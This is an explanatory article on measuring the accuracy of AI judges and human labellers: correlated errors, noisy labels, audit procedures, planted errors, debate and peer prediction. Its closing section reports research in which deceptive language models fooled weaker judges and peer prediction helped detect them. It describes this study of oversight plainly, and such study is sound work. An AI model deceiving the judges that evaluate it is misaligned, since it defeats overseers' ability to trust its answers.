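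| Correlation between errors | Agreement between the judges | Answers both accept | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 450 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 525 | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 600 | 75% |

When two judges agree more often but are individually no more or less accurate, an answer that both accept is less likely to be right. With a correlation of 1, the second judge adds no information.

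Real panels have the same problem. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. With independent judges, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. In the study of decision models, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of texts rated on a scale. On one set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

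Disagreement among the judges is still useful for deciding which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's test, the majority verdict was right on only 63% of the items that divided the panel. But people also need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, just as they do with a single judge's confident ones.

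## What if the human labels are wrong too?

The methods for correcting a judge's score treat human labels as the truth. If the labels contain mistakes, the corrected score estimates the share of answers the labellers would mark right, which may differ from the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and people mislabel a random 10% of its answers. They mark 810 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones as right, so labelling every answer would give an accuracy of 82% instead of 90%. Prediction-powered inference would also give estimates centred on 82%, however many answers people labelled.

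Wrong labels also distort the judge's measured error rates. The judge in the running example grades 80% of the answers correctly. If 90% of the labels are right and the labellers' mistakes are independent of the judge's, the judge agrees with the labels on only 74% of the answers, so it looks less accurate than it is. If people mislabel only answers that the judge also gets wrong, agreement rises to 90%, which overstates the judge's accuracy.

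### Carelessness, missing expertise and real disagreement

Some labellers know the subject but misread a sentence or lose concentration. Different people usually make these mistakes on different answers, so taking a vote removes many of them.

A majority vote doesn't help when most labellers lack the knowledge a question requires, just as it doesn't help when most judges accept the same wrong answer. Labellers with the right knowledge can be hard to find. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), even a slight mismatch between a labeller's specialism and a report's subject slowed the work and led to more errors. Second labellers with slightly different backgrounds often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

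On other questions, informed people differ because the claim has more than one reasonable reading. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer and labels it true. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant may raise the risk. Whether the label is right depends on whether the claim is about the common variants or the whole gene. Adding more labellers can't settle this, but rewording the claim to specify which variants it covers could.

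It can be hard to predict which claims labellers will disagree on. For *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two language models labelled 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, and a person settled their disagreements. The models disagreed on 41% of the objective claims and 38% of the subjective ones. That difference could be chance, but the objective claims were evidently no easier to label.

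### Two students and a judge

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two graduate students label the same 200 claims from biographies and compared their labels with verdicts from the judge, GPT-5-nano. The students agreed with each other on 73.0% of the claims. The judge agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%. The researchers concluded that the judge performs about as well as an individual human labeller.

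The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show how often the judge is right, because the same agreement rates are possible at different levels of accuracy. With only two possible labels, all three must have agreed on about 63% of the claims. The judge was the odd one out on about 10%, and each student on 13% or 14%. If the majority was always right, the judge was right on about 90% of the claims and the students on 86% or 87%. If all three were right whenever they agreed, but the odd one out was right whenever they didn't, the judge was right on only 73% and the students on about 77%. In either case, the accuracies would be lower if all three sometimes made the same mistake.

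The sample is also too small to show that the judge really agreed with the students more than they agreed with each other.

### When more than one label is defensible

Evaluators usually make labellers pick one option, even when a labeller thinks two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects the choice of a judge.

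Suppose 100 informed people label the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s as true or false. Thirty think that only "true" is reasonable, ten think that only "false" is, and sixty would accept either. If those sixty choose "true" when in doubt, 90% of the labels are "true", but if they choose "false", 70% are "false". The majority label reverses even though nobody's opinion of the claim has changed. A judge that also rates both labels as reasonable but outputs the minority one would count as wrong.

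Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula in which each letter stands for a table of probabilities:

observed labels = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of people who would accept each set of options after careful thought, E is the chance that a lapse of attention changes the set, and F is the chance that a person picks each option from the set. An evaluator sees only the final labels, which could come from real disagreement, carelessness or arbitrary tie-breaking. For simplicity, Guerdan and colleagues assume that E and F are the same for all labellers.

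They then tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge ranked best by a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable labels. Toxicity is more open to interpretation than most facts, so the loss is probably smaller for factual accuracy. To avoid this loss, an evaluator can let labellers select every option they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable.

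### How often do specialists miss errors?

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when labellers have the right expertise but the work is very demanding. They studied deep research reports, which language models write after searching and combining many sources. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single difficult claim can take hours.

The researchers recruited PhD students as specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each specialist wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on. Three AI systems wrote the reports, and each specialist chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers selected about 40 claims per report, favouring important claims and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

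A quarter of the claims that each specialist received were hidden tests with known answers. The final test set has 143 of these, including 120 that the researchers had made false by altering a real sentence from a report. They based the alterations on mistakes that AI systems had made in the pilot:

- **Sourcing errors:** One altered sentence about antibiotic resistance swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
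- **Analysis errors:** One report put the prevalence of resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the altered sentence made it one in every 300.
- **Overgeneralisation:** One sentence listed persistence among several factors linked to language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor.

This design needs little expertise because the researchers only had to confirm that each alteration made the sentence wrong. The other 23 test claims were true, narrow statements with clear citations.

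The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that full payment depended on passing them. They still judged only 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the test claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they accepted. Faulty test claims can't explain many of these mistakes, because the specialists confirmed 99.3% of the intended verdicts when they later saw how the researchers had made the claims.

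This doesn't mean that 39% of the specialists' other labels were wrong, because the other claims contained far fewer errors. If the specialists accepted 90% of true claims, they would have caught about 55% of the planted errors. About 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported, so at the same rates the specialists would label about 81% of all the other claims correctly.

### Making the judge bring evidence

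Huang and colleagues then let an AI judge challenge the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A specialist labels each claim without help.
2. The judge checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasoning.
3. The specialist compares the judge's case with the reasons for the existing label, and changes the label only if the judge's case is stronger.
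4. The researchers score the judge against the revised labels.

The researchers ran three audit rounds with increasingly capable judges. The last two rounds used DeepFact-Eval, an agent they built to read whole documents and ask follow-up questions about them.

| Round | Judge | Labels right on hidden test claims | Claims needing a specialist's attention | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
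| Initial labels | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The specialists did not simply accept the judge's verdicts. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of who was right before and after an audit, and its totals match those of the first audit round.

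| Before the audit | Test claims | Labels right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and specialist both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the judge right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The judge alone was right on 104 test claims and the specialists alone on 87, but together they got 115 right. Specialists accepted four-fifths of the judge's correct challenges and rejected a similar share of its incorrect ones. They corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the judge had both got wrong, because the judge had no reason to challenge those labels. A different judge could challenge them in a later round. Part of the improvement may come from specialists taking a second look at disputed claims, and these figures don't separate that from the effect of the judge's evidence.

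Huang and colleagues used the final labels to compare several automatic checkers. Four older ones, including SAFE and VeriScore, were right on 52% to 59% of the 621 claims. DeepFact-Eval was right on 83% with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5. About 59% of the claims were supported, so the older checkers did no better than a checker that accepted everything. The older checkers were meant for simple facts that a short passage can confirm, and they often rejected true claims for lack of evidence.

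### Do the revised labels favour the judge?

The researchers scored the judge, DeepFact-Eval, against labels it had helped revise. Every accepted challenge changes a label to match the judge's verdict, so an audit can only raise the judge's score, even if specialists accept challenges at random.

The hidden test claims show how large this effect was in the first round, because their correct verdicts are fixed. The judge was right on 73% of these 143 claims. It matched the specialists' initial labels on 80 of them (56%) and the labels revised after the audit on 116 (81%). The initial labels therefore understated the judge's accuracy by 17 points, and the revised labels overstated it by eight. Twenty of the judge's wrong verdicts were counted as correct because they matched the revised labels. Specialists had changed a correct label in only four of these cases. In the other 16, they and the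 judge had made the same mistake from the start.

By the third round, about 9% of the test labels were still wrong. If the other labels are about as accurate, these mistakes could raise one checker's score by up to nine points and lower another's by up to nine, creating a gap of up to 18 points. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 beat the best of the four older checkers by 25 points, which is more than wrong labels could explain. It beat GPT-Researcher, a more recent research agent, by 14 points, which label errors could in principle explain.

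Drift can be much worse when people merely review a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks, sometimes with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident, but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Scoring the model against labels it had influenced raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

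Huang and colleagues also compared DeepFact-Eval with labels that it had no part in making. It disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's own evidence did not support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the two explanations without knowing which came from the agent. They sided with the agent in only four of the ten cases they could decide, which shows why each challenge to a label needs careful review. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, other experts relabelled 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and they agreed with the agent on 28. But they could use language models and search engines, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

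Some safeguards can limit drift. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual text labelling, showed people the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement. Huang and colleagues plan to have specialists recheck DeepFact's labels whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them. Keeping the initial labels also lets an evaluator measure how far the revised labels have moved towards the judge's verdicts.

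### What kind of AI help improves human fact-checking?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work people should see. The study used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies, each labeled by high-quality human raters. The AI checker searched the web and took its verdict and confidence from 50 attempts at each sentence.

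The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave groups of workers different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Workers who saw only search results and selected quotations did better than unassisted workers when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. These effects largely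 cancelled out, so only the workers who saw just the evidence did clearly better overall than unassisted workers.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority view of workers who saw only the evidence raised accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because workers from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy may be somewhat lower on new sentences.

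In a later round, workers with more practice labelled 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. On the low-confidence sentences, seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered it. An evaluator therefore has to keep testing whether the help works as labellers improve.

DeepFact's specialists saw the judge's verdict and reasoning as well as its evidence, but their labels still improved greatly. They had more expertise than the online workers, and they had already given their own labels before seeing the judge's reasoning against those labels. These differences may explain the result, but neither study tested them directly.

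### Testing judges with planted errors

Evaluators can also test a judge on claims they know to be true or false because of how they made them. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues took 500 claims directly from scientific papers and asked judges whether the same papers supported them. The judges accepted 74% to 90% of the claims, depending on the judge and search method. This test measures sensitivity without a human verdict on each claim. It doesn't measure specificity, since a judge that accepted everything would score 100%.

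Planted errors can measure specificity only if judges catch them about as often as natural errors. Suppose the judge in the running example rejects 90% of planted errors but only 70% of natural ones. Correcting its raw score of 60% with the planted-error rate gives (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 62.5%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

Chen and colleagues tried to make planted errors more realistic. A language model altered true claims, for example by changing Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney. The same model then judged whether a language model might plausibly write each false claim, and replaced the implausible ones. This removes obvious fakes, but the remaining errors reflect one model's idea of a plausible mistake. An evaluator still needs some human labels on natural errors to find out whether planted errors are equally hard to catch.

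### Later events and formal proofs

Some questions, such as next month's inflation rate or the winner of an upcoming election, have no known answer until after the model responds. Neither the model nor the judge can have learned the answer in training, and the evaluator can score both against the published result. Huang and colleagues mention RealTime QA, a test that uses newly announced questions about current events. The method is slow and can't cover claims about the distant past, and someone still has to decide whether the event matches the wording of the question.

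New evidence can also cast doubt on an old label. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. They measured a broader set of conditions, so they don't clearly show that the original claim is false, but they make an unqualified "true" harder to defend.

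In mathematics, a formal proof checker can replace the human verdict. The author writes the statement and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules, so an evaluator doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. But the program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so Lean would accept a proof that the difference between two natural numbers is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A person who understands both the question and the formal language still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

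### Debate before a weaker judge

If nobody can easily check an answer, a second model may be able to point out its errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions with the same kind of defence but no critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, which a program could grade.

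The table gives the change in macro-F1 from adding a critic. For a reviewed set of correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
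| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but remained statistically significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was enough.

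These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. An evaluator also needs some problems with known answers to check whether the critic is better than the judge. A critic that makes the same mistake as the strong model will not flag it.

The debates also helped the researchers find faults in automatic grading. Some tasks in BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, had tests that did not match the written instructions. A program can then reliably check a solution against the wrong requirement, as can also happen with formal proofs.

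### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating labellers' accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, such as the majority view, and uses the guess to estimate each labeller's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

The case of the two students and the judge shows how this is possible. Suppose each labeller is equally accurate on true and false claims, and their mistakes are independent. If two labellers have accuracies a and b, then

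2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

For the two students, the left side is 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. For the judge paired with each student, it is 0.53 and 0.54. Multiplying the judge's two values and dividing by the students' value gives (2j − 1)² = 0.53 × 0.54 / 0.46 = 0.62, where j is the judge's accuracy. The judge would then be right about 89% of the time and each student about 84%. The equation has a second solution, in which the judge is right 11% of the time, so we also have to assume that labellers do better than chance.

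These estimates depend heavily on the three labellers making mistakes independently. If they do, we would expect all three to be wrong together on fewer than one of the 200 claims. If they instead shared a mistake on 20 of the claims they agreed about, their true accuracies would be around ten points lower than estimated, and we couldn't detect this from the agreement figures, which would be the same. Language models often share errors, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when they are used as a panel of judges.

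Peer prediction uses agreement differently. It rewards an answer for making other models' answers easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a language model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions. The expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's, and the second model earns

score = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

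If seeing one model's answer raises the probability of another model's answer from 20% to 40%, the first answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability instead falls from 20% to 10%, the first answer scores about −0.69. The evaluator averages these scores over many pairs of models.

If all the models start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related, no model can expect to gain by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues proved that this still holds approximately when starting beliefs differ, if there are enough models and experts and their beliefs are drawn independently from the same population.

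In experiments, peer prediction could distinguish honest from deceptive answers even when the answering models were over 100 times the size of the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Training with peer-prediction scores also restored most of the truthfulness lost by a model that had learned to deceive.

These scores rank models against one another but don't measure what share of answers are right. They also reward honesty rather than accuracy. If several models honestly give Sydney as the capital of Australia, each answer makes the others easier to predict, so they all earn credit.
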